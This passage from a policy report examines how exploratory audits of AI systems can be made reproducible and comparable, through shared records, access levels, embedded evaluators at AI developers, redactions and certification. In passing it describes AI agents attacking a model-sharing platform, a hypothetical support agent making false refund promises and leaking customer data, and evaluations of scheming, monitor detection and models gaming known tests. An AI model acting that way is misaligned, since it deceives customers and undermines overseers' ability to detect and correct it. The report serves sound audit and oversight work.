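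In a long conversation, one different reply can spoil the rest of the replay. Suppose Team A's saved third message is "So you'll pay me on Friday?" If the agent has just refused the refund during the replay, the message makes no sense. The team can stop there, as *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) does when it reruns an agent's archived code and an output differs from the record. Or a tester can pursue the same goal in new words, as long as they record the change.

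Tools that use live data also make tests hard to repeat, because the data changes. Team A's test order had arrived 35 days before the test, but if another team repeats the test a month later, it will have arrived 65 days before. The agent may also have paid the refund already, or the retailer may have changed its policy. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) avoids this for workplace assistants by preparing everything the agent could have seen at a given moment before the runs start, which made batches of runs exactly repeatable. The retailer could build a test shop with a fixed date and orders that reset after each run. It should still run some tests on the live system, in case the agent behaves differently there.

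If the old release is still available, the retailer should replay the attack on it and the new release on the same day. If the false promise appears in 10 of 40 runs on the old release and in none on the new one, the fix has probably worked for that wording. If it appears on neither, something else has changed, and the replay is no evidence that the fix worked.

### A minimum record for the two teams

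Auditors can't publish everything they save. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), lists the minimum to share: the purpose of the test, the method, the system and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. With this information, a second team could judge whether the results apply to its own question, but might not be able to rerun the test. ISED recommends sharing openly by default, and giving trusted bodies and the developer more detail than the public.

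The table adapts this to the retailer's case. Confidential records go to the retailer, a regulator or a second audit team that has agreed not to publish them. Until there is a dispute or a new test, sealed records stay with someone whom neither the retailer nor the auditors control.

| Record | Who can see it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The brief, the sessions spent on each topic, and what the team didn't test | Public | Telling "no problem found" from "nobody looked" |
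| Dates, the agent's release and model version, the type of account and the access level | Public | Checking whether two teams tested the same thing |
| Every version of the criterion, with the reason for each change and its effect | Public | Grading another agent by the same rule |
| Each finding, with its conditions, attempts, failures, and what would make it out of date | Public | Judging how serious it is and whether it still applies |
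| Who chose and paid the auditors, and who could remove material from the report | Public | Judging whether someone steered the work |
| Full transcripts and session sheets, including dead ends | Confidential | Regrading the evidence and following the team's decisions |
| The system prompt, settings, tool calls and refund policy in force | Confidential | Recreating the conditions for a replay |
| Versions and prompts of any AI tools the auditors used, with the auditors' edits | Confidential | Separating the auditors' judgement from the software's |
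| Messages that trigger a dangerous fault | Confidential | Fixing the fault and testing the fix |
| Test conversations saved for the next audit | Sealed | Testing a new release that nobody has prepared for them |
| A copy of the logs from outside the retailer's software | Sealed | Settling a dispute about what the agent did |

There are two main reasons to withhold details. The first is that publishing them could be dangerous. If Team A published the exact words that make the agent reveal another customer's address, anyone could use them until the retailer fixed the fault. For a test about biological weapons, the questions and answers might be dangerous.

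The second is that publishing a test can spoil it. Once the test conversations are public, the retailer could adjust its agent to handle those and little else, or a supplier could use them to train its next model, perhaps by accident. The agent would then do better on the test without being safer for customers. ISED warns that holding back a few questions isn't enough, because developers can generate similar ones from the public ones. Reed and colleagues still recommend publishing at least one example, with sensitive parts removed, so readers can see what sort of test it was.

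The more a team withholds, the more readers have to take on trust. STREAM partly deals with this by giving credit for withheld details if an independent party has seen them and publicly confirms what they contain. A specific confirmation, such as "Team B replayed the saved messages on release 14 and got a false promise in 9 of 40 runs", is much more useful than "Team B is satisfied with the method".

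*Audit Cards* acknowledges that thorough reporting may be a burden for small teams. If Team A can't record everything, it should start with what nobody can reconstruct afterwards: dated transcripts, the number of attempts, the criterion in use at the time, and the reasons for each change of direction. Other details, such as who paid for the audit, can be added later.

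## How access to the developer's systems limits comparison

Even if Team A shares every record it kept, Team B may be unable to check the audit, because some of the evidence is held only by the retailer or its model supplier. The company under audit usually decides how much of that evidence an auditor sees. In 2026, two of the largest AI developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, and people soon disagreed about whether the terms were good enough.

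### From the chat window to the training records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while answering), and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access means information about how the company built and uses the system, such as code, training data, documents and internal test results.

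Team A had only black-box access, through the public chat window. Casper and colleagues argue that this is very limiting because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss unusual failures. Auditors also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the agent won't discuss a complaint, Team A can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer.

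Deeper access can also make measurements more precise. A black-box auditor who wants to know how often a model would begin its answer to a question with "Yes" has to ask hundreds of times and count, while a grey-box auditor may be able to read the probability directly.

The argument is strongest for claims about what a model might be able to do. It is weaker for the retailer's agent, which customers use only through a chat window. A transcript of a false promise is good evidence that the agent makes false promises, and access to the weights would mostly help explain why.

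Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it adds | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; minimal information | Basic assurance, and a chance to find dangerous abilities before release | Little for security, but evaluators may miss abilities that outputs alone don't reveal |
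| AL2 | Some of the model's internals; substantial information | Better-targeted tests and less noisy measurements | Evaluators could work out trade secrets, such as the model's size |
| AL3 | All of the model's internals; comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | Someone could steal the model, tamper with it or leak ways around its safeguards |

The levels are a convenient shorthand, but an audit may not fit any of them. Suppose Team B could read the retailer's instructions to the agent and a sample of past conversations. It would have substantial information but only black-box access to the model. The retailer rents the model, so it couldn't offer access to the weights. Auditors should therefore report separately what they could query and what they could read.

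Charnock and colleagues also count time as part of access. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days before a model's release, while others get none. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. To repeat an audit after a model is updated, a second team also needs continued access to the old version.

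### Equal skill, unequal access

Suppose the retailer's instructions contain an out-of-date rule that customers can't get refunds on gift-card purchases. When a customer mentions a gift card, the agent repeats this rule about half the time. Team B reads the instructions, notices the rule and tests it in five conversations, which gives the team about a 97% chance of seeing the false statement at least once.

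Team A has no particular reason to think of gift cards. If one in 50 of its test customers mentions one, each conversation has a 1% chance of exposing the fault. After 60 conversations, Team A has only about a 45% chance of having seen it. The teams' reports will probably differ, even though the teams may be equally skilled.

Access can also change how serious a finding looks. Team B may treat a false promise as minor because it knows that staff check every refund before paying it, which Team A can't learn from the chat window. Reading documents also leaves Team B less time to pose as a confused customer.

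In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, the non-profit evaluator, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". An equally careful reviewer with only the public version would have had no grounds for that objection.

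Auditors should also report the access they asked for and didn't get. Suppose Team B asks for payment records to check whether customers received the refunds the agent promised, and the retailer refuses on privacy grounds. If Team B leaves this out, readers may assume it checked the payments and found nothing wrong, or didn't think to check them. If it reports the refusal and the reason, readers know the question is open and that another team with the same access couldn't answer it either. A company may also be less likely to refuse if it knows its refusals will be public.

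*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which staff from the lab Transluce can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the company's AI agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final model couldn't have caught the problem behind the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.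 Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but a test of the finished model can't reveal a gap in the company's monitoring.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise soon after. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report, describes six people with company laptops, desks, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data and details of model architecture.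 METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations. If METR and SecureBio reached different conclusions about the same model, readers would first need to know what each had been able to see.

In November, OpenAI announced its own programme, which involves four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details come from that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce, and the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

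| Organisation | What it will examine | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, logs and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
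| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions |
| Goodfire | How a model's internals change during training | The model's internals | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

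These assessments may turn up a lot, but the four organisations will answer different questions with different evidence. If all four reports are reassuring, that won't mean four teams have confirmed the same finding.

Critics mostly objected that the access falls short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This is a serious limit for an exploratory audit, because a chance remark from an engineer may tell the auditors where to look.

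OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls the four organisations good choices, but considers it a retreat from Altman's pledge. The critics seem to be right about the level of access, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

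Auditors with written permission may still learn little if staff are afraid to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warn that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak openly since OpenAI fired the three of them. The three have a grievance against the company, and others may describe the mood differently. But if their account is right, two teams with identical contracts could learn very different things from interviews a few months apart.

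### A minimum standard

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point as OpenAI, that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Outside evaluations in general do have a standard for minimum operating conditions, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.).

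The standard calls for access "sufficient" for the claim an auditor wants to make, which seems right. The chat window is enough to test whether the agent makes false promises, but not whether it looks up an order before answering. However, "sufficient" is too vague. Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify which kind of access an evaluator needs in which situation, so a developer and an auditor could both claim to follow it and still disagree about what access is required.

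AEF-1 may be more useful for now as a common format. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other evaluators did the same, readers could check whether the audits were done under similar conditions before comparing the findings.

Readers would also want to know how independent the evaluators were. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve each member of the team. OpenAI has good security reasons to screen people who will see unreleased models, but screening would also let a company reject auditors it expects to be difficult. A report should therefore state whether the company rejected anyone.

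### Vetoes, redactions and delays

A developer can also limit comparison after an audit is finished if it has the right to veto the report or redact parts of it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR before the October terms applied to them. They relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions.

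A developer that didn't veto one audit may still have vetoed others. If it commissioned ten audits and blocked the six least favorable, the auditors behind the other four could all truthfully report that it hadn't vetoed theirs. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but readers would need a list of every review it commissioned, including unpublished ones, to rule it out.

Redaction is a bigger obstacle to reproducing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024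 and October 2025, though a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It could redact anything non-public, which is much broader than the categories in the October terms, perhaps because the work had begun in August. METR could at least disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. A second opinion would therefore be especially useful, but outsiders can't give one without seeing the evidence.

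A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report or the missing information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. The letter repeats METR's central estimate of about twice the earlier rate but omits the range of 1.3 to 3 times.

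Delays before publication can also limit comparison. OpenAI's terms include disclosure periods, which give the company time to fix a dangerous fault before publication. But if the company replaces the model during that time, a second team may read about a fault that it can no longer test for.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues describe how evaluators could leak ways around a model's safeguards, or misuse a version that has none. An evaluator who works for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another. A team that has examined two developers is therefore in the best position to compare them, but each developer also has the most reason to worry about that team. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

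Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can read sensitive documents in a supervised room, use accounts that expire, or run tests on a model's internals through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. A company can appoint one person to handle evaluators' requests. These measures would take time to set up, but they make it harder to justify refusing all access.

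Anthropic's reason for its redactions is also plausible. If one danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing a description of what made it faster could speed it up further. But this is a much weaker reason for not letting a second trusted evaluator read the evidence in confidence.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Some people test AI systems without asking the developer. They can't read internal documents, but the developer doesn't choose them, set their questions or edit their reports. They may be the most independent check available for a finding that anyone could reproduce through the chat window, such as the false refund promise.

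Outside auditors also risk the retailer closing their accounts for breaking its terms of use, or threatening to sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which AI companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for research done in good faith and under rules for disclosing faults. Such a promise would help people repeat black-box findings, but it wouldn't help them check a claim that depends on internal logs, because it protects the access they already have and doesn't add any.

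### Comparing audits despite unequal access

The simplest way to make two audits comparable is to match the access before they start. METR tried something close to this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. This makes a comparison fairer, although companies that formally grant the same access can still differ in the quality of their records or how openly their staff talk.

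If the audits are already finished, the teams can label each finding with the access it required. Suppose 3 of the 6 findings that only Team B reported came from the retailer's instructions or past conversations. Without those 3, Team A has 12 findings and Team B has 7, and both teams reported 4 of the 15 distinct findings. The overlap rises only from 22% to 27%, so unequal access explains little of the disagreement. This check is rough, because Team B would have found other things if it had spent its reading time on chats.

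Limiting the team with more access to what the other team has also wastes information. If Team B had set aside the instructions for the sake of a fair comparison with Team A, the retailer might never have learned about the gift-card rule. So it makes sense to match access when comparing two agents or two teams, and to use all available access when looking for faults.

When evidence can't leave the developer's offices, a second team can examine it there. In METR's case, another evaluator could read the redacted evidence at Anthropic's offices and publish only whether it reached a similar estimate. METR's own analysis of the benchmark scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of calculation, so a competent second team might well get a different figure from the same data. The comparison would give readers a better idea of how much the estimate depends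 on who made it.

A new team working from the first team's audit trail would be limited to what the first team had collected. It should therefore be able to request more data, and the developer should not choose which data it receives.

The third remedy is to limit each conclusion to what the team's access can support, which takes almost no extra work and is possible for any team. Team A could report that "in 40 conversations through the public chat window, the agent revealed no address that we recognised as a customer's, and we couldn't see its tool calls", rather than that "the agent doesn't reveal customers' data". For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, the reviewers had seen a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the report's public version. They tried to mark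 each place where this non-public evidence had influenced their conclusions.

METR's two reviews of the August report show why such labels are useful. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also had extensive internal data. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because both reviews came from METR and covered the same report, a reader could easily give them equal weight if they didn't state what access the reviewers had.

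Deep access probably makes an audit better, but fewer people can repeat it. For each person a developer would let read an agent's training records, perhaps a few hundred could test the agent through its chat window. When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

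Auditors can sometimes turn what they learn from private access into a test that anyone can run. Once Team B has found the gift-card rule in the retailer's instructions, it can write a message that triggers the false statement and publish that message with the failure rate. Other teams can then send the message without seeing the instructions. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models has no equivalent public test, so it will stay hard to check until Anthropic lets someone else read the evidence.

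## What exploratory audits can support in regulation and certification

Suppose the retailer now wants a certificate for its agent. The evidence is Team A's 12 findings, Team B's 10, and one confirmatory test. A certifier has to decide from these whether to grant the certificate, and may have to defend that decision to the retailer, its customers or a competitor.

### What a certificate asserts

A certificate is an independent body's statement that a named product met a stated standard when examined. It doesn't mean the product is safe in every respect, though many buyers will read it that way. An assessment against defined standards can trigger mandatory fixes or determine whether a product reaches the market, according to Bogen's report classifying kinds of assessment (CDT, 2025).

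ISAE 3000 is an international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. Practitioners may accept a job under it only if the criteria are suitable, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results, which in this report's terms makes the verdict reproducible.

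Team A counts omissions as "harm to users" and Team B doesn't, so that criterion is unreliable. "The agent promises a refund that the policy forbids" is much more reliable, but it is incomplete as a standard for the whole agent because it doesn't cover leaked addresses. Certifiers will often face this trade-off, because criteria narrow enough to apply consistently tend to miss other problems.

Certifying a general-purpose model as safe is harder still. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judged by early 2025 that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to do this. In September 2026, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* still called it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and found little agreement about the key risks. Certifying one support agent that does a few known tasks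 is more realistic.

### The argument against using exploratory audits

The argument that exploratory audits can't support certification goes roughly like this:

1. Certification must treat like cases alike.
2. To treat like cases alike, certifiers need criteria fixed in advance.
3. Exploratory auditors change their criteria as they work.
4. So exploratory audits can't support certification.

Certifiers should treat like cases alike. If the retailer's agent fails because its auditors counted omissions, and a rival with the same fault passes because its auditors didn't, the rival's certificate misleads buyers and is unfair to the retailer. But certifiers can act on a danger even if they never checked earlier products for it. When engineers find an unexpected crack in one aircraft, the regulator can ground it and order inspections of every other aircraft of that type. A certifier who learns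 that one agent leaks addresses can likewise test the others for the same fault.

Certifiers need to fix their criteria before they see the results that decide the verdict, and to use the same criteria for every applicant, but they can base those criteria on earlier exploration of the product. Team A worked out what counts as a false refund promise by exploring, then fixed the definition before running 200 new requests. A certifier could apply the same definition to a rival agent.

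A criterion that comes from exploring one product may still be unfair to that product. Team B found that the retailer's agent repeats an outdated rule about gift cards. If the certifier adds a test that covers only gift cards, the rival will probably pass, even if its instructions contain an outdated rule about sale items. A fairer test would cover every payment method and type of purchase that either shop offers.

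Fixed criteria also don't guarantee consistent verdicts. Suppose an agent passes if it makes false promises in fewer than 5% of 200 test requests, and its true rate is exactly 5%. It has about a 45% chance of passing. Two teams that ran this test on fresh samples would reach opposite verdicts about half the time. If the retailer could commission three such tests and show the certifier only the best, the agent's chance of passing would rise to 84%. The certifier should therefore require applicants to register each test before it starts.

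A stricter rule would require the team to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. The agent could then fail at most 4 of the 200 requests, so Team A's result of 9 failures would no longer pass. But the stricter rule would reject an agent with a true failure rate of only 2% about 37% of the time, so the certifier may want a larger sample. The certifier should publish its chosen rule before testing.

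Exploratory auditors often change their criteria, but many of their findings don't depend on the change. Revealing another customer's address was a problem under any definition Team A might have used. The certifier can use the log of changes to identify the findings that do depend on a new definition, such as the omissions about complaints.

An exploratory audit can justify refusing a certificate, since a single verified leak may be enough, but it can't justify granting one by itself, because its tests aren't a representative sample of what customers ask.

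### What fixed tests miss

Under New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools, auditors calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and employers publish a summary. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability. Applicants can compare the published ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can comply by publishing it.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The investigators couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply.

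Reviewers disagreed about compliance even with this narrow rule. The city department that enforces it reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, which they reported in December 2025.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, also from September 2026, uses the law as a warning and says its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour. That seems right, but the low compliance is a weak argument against fixed metrics, because employers could have ignored a demand for open-ended audits just as easily if it had the same loophole and weak enforcement.

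One argument against relying on fixed metrics is that companies can prepare for them. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the standard laboratory test for diesel emissions and cut pollution while the test was running. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI system could similarly perform better on a known set of test questions about refunds than in ordinary use, even if its developer didn't mean to cheat. An auditor who can ask other questions has a better chance of noticing the difference.

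### Assurance levels and the freedom to change scope

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for predefined criteria as well as the freedom to change scope midway. To reconcile the two, it proposes keeping an audit's goals stable while letting its methods change. It recommends preregistration, but also recommends that auditors be able to define their own metrics, because a company could otherwise limit them to tests it knows it will pass.

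Auditors can preregister the test that decides a verdict and still follow surprises in other parts of the audit. But the certifier needs to say how following a surprise affects the verdict. If Team A moves two days of work from testing refunds to investigating privacy, it may no longer have time to complete the refund test, and the certifier shouldn't treat the missing result as a pass.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit of a leading developer. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are the paper's projections as of January 2026.

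| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of several versions of one system; the company's own statements, mostly taken on trust | Practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, logs and staff interviews; repeats of some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
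| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, staff and decisions; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Possibly late 2027 |

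Team A's ten-day audit through a public chat window wouldn't reach even AAL-1. This matters less for a shop's support agent than for a leading developer, but the scale shows how much Team A took on trust.

The assurance levels mostly measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditors. Two teams auditing at AAL-2 could still disagree about whether an omission counts as harm. The paper treats agreement as a separate measure of audit quality and suggests checking whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. A certificate should ideally report both the assurance level and the result of this check.

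### A fixed core with an exploratory part

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to give every product the same core test and let the auditors explore separately. For support agents, the core test might contain 200 new refund requests, 200 attempts to obtain another customer's data, and a set of questions about customers' rights. The auditors apply fixed criteria, and the certifier knows in advance what result is good enough.

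The auditors spend the rest of their time exploring. They report each finding with its conditions and number of attempts, but the findings don't count toward the core score. If they find something serious, the certifier can pause the decision while someone verifies the finding. If they find something new but less urgent, the certifier can write a test for it, add the test to the next version of the core, and give every certified agent the same deadline for passing.

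Buyers may look only at the core score. To make that less likely, the certificate itself could include a line such as "passed core version 3; two exploratory findings unresolved". The certifier should also state how much exploring the auditors did.

### Testing the developer's claims

Apollo Research starts from claims instead of a common list of tests. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, evaluators who work inside AI companies try to verify or falsify what the developers say about safety. The proposal concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly subverts its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that developers need to be able to make with confidence:

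1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. The company would detect reasoning about subversion.

This suits exploratory work because the claim stays fixed while the evaluators are free to try to refute it however they like. One verified attempt at subversion would refute the claim that the model never tried to subvert anyone. Evaluators could test the claim about detection by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the company's monitors catch. Two teams would most easily disagree about the claim on evaluations, because they may have different ideas of what makes an evaluation strong.

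Apollo Research is now piloting this at OpenAI in four areas that match these claims. It has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under, which should help readers judge how rigorously it could test each claim.

The retailer could also claim, for example, that the agent never reveals one customer's data to another, that fewer than 5% of refund requests lead to a false promise, and that staff check every refund before paying it. The third claim would settle part of the argument about severity, since Team B considers false promises minor only because of those checks.

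The weakness is that the retailer might claim very little. If it claims only that the agent states the refund deadline correctly, the auditors could verify that and the retailer could advertise a successful audit. So the certifier or a regulator should decide which claims an applicant must make.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) goes further, arguing that regulation should require AI developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that they have considered all the important threats. It proposes halting development if the justification is inadequate, and argues that developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions. Halting would be an extreme response for a support agent, but requiring developers to state their assumptions would still be useful. If the retailer said that its three claims covered every serious harm,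 and Team B found that the agent gives worse help to customers who write in broken English, that single finding would be good evidence that the list was incomplete.

### What to borrow from financial auditing

Financial auditors also use judgement and change their plans when they find something odd. Their profession allows their work to differ but expects them to leave records that someone else can check.

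In the United States, auditors of public companies must document their work well enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what they did, when they did it, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. They must also record who did the work and who reviewed it. International standards contain a similar test. This test is realistic for an exploratory audit because the outside auditor only has to be able to follow the work, not agree with it.

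Team A's session sheet from the fourth day would pass most of this test. An outsider could see what the tester tried, how often, and why. But the sheet lists the tester only as "one tester" and has no record of a review. A reviewer might have asked how the tester knew that the unfamiliar address was "probably test data".

The American rules also forbid auditors from deleting anything once they close the file. They can add material later if they record the date, the reason and who added it. An AI audit team could adopt this rule with almost no extra effort, and doing so would make it much harder to rewrite a criterion after the retailer complained.

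Someone also has to inspect the audit files. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, inspects a selection of their audits every year. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, it found that the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in at least one area. Inspectors often choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a deficiency doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. But these auditors were trained and had detailed standards to follow, so it would be unwise to trust AI audits that nobody inspects. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body for AI, which could withdraw auditors' accreditation. It suggests inspectors could have a second auditor with equal access redo an audit.

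Financial auditors also have an established way to deal with missing evidence. If the gap could matter but affects only part of the accounts, they give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, they disclaim an opinion, meaning they say they can't give one. They give an adverse opinion only when they have evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong.

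*Frontier AI Auditing* goes a little further, saying that auditors should draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification. It cites the financial auditing standards on modified opinions. Under those standards, though, an auditor would normally issue a qualified opinion or a disclaimer when the client withholds evidence, since a refusal alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The financial approach seems better for certification. A certifier can refuse the certificate under either approach, and the financial one doesn't require accusing the company of something the certifier can't prove.

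Suppose the retailer cites privacy and won't let Team B see its payment records. Team B should first ask for records with the names removed. If the retailer still refuses, the certificate could exclude any claim about whether customers receive the refunds they are promised. If that claim is essential to the certificate, there should be no certificate.

### What current rules require and leave open

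The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. It would apply to the retailer's model supplier if that company had signed it, but not to the retailer's agent. Signatories must make their model evaluations reproducible, meaning that the same inputs, code and conditions give consistent results. They must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. However, the Code doesn't set a figure for how closely results should agree or explain how a second team should reproduce an open-ended test.

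The Code also specifies when companies need independent assessors, as Tech Policy Press notes in an article on how to fund them. Many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what qualifications and independence assessors should have.

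Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the bill includes rules on access to audit results, how long to keep them and what to publish. Developers must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. An auditor can check fairly consistently whether a developer has followed its framework, but because developers write their own, two could both pass even though one had promised much less.

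California has two new laws on AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition, which gave evidence at hearings on the measures. One calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and the other bars anyone who isn't on a state register from offering AI audits. Registration may keep out unqualified auditors, but two registered teams could still use different criteria.

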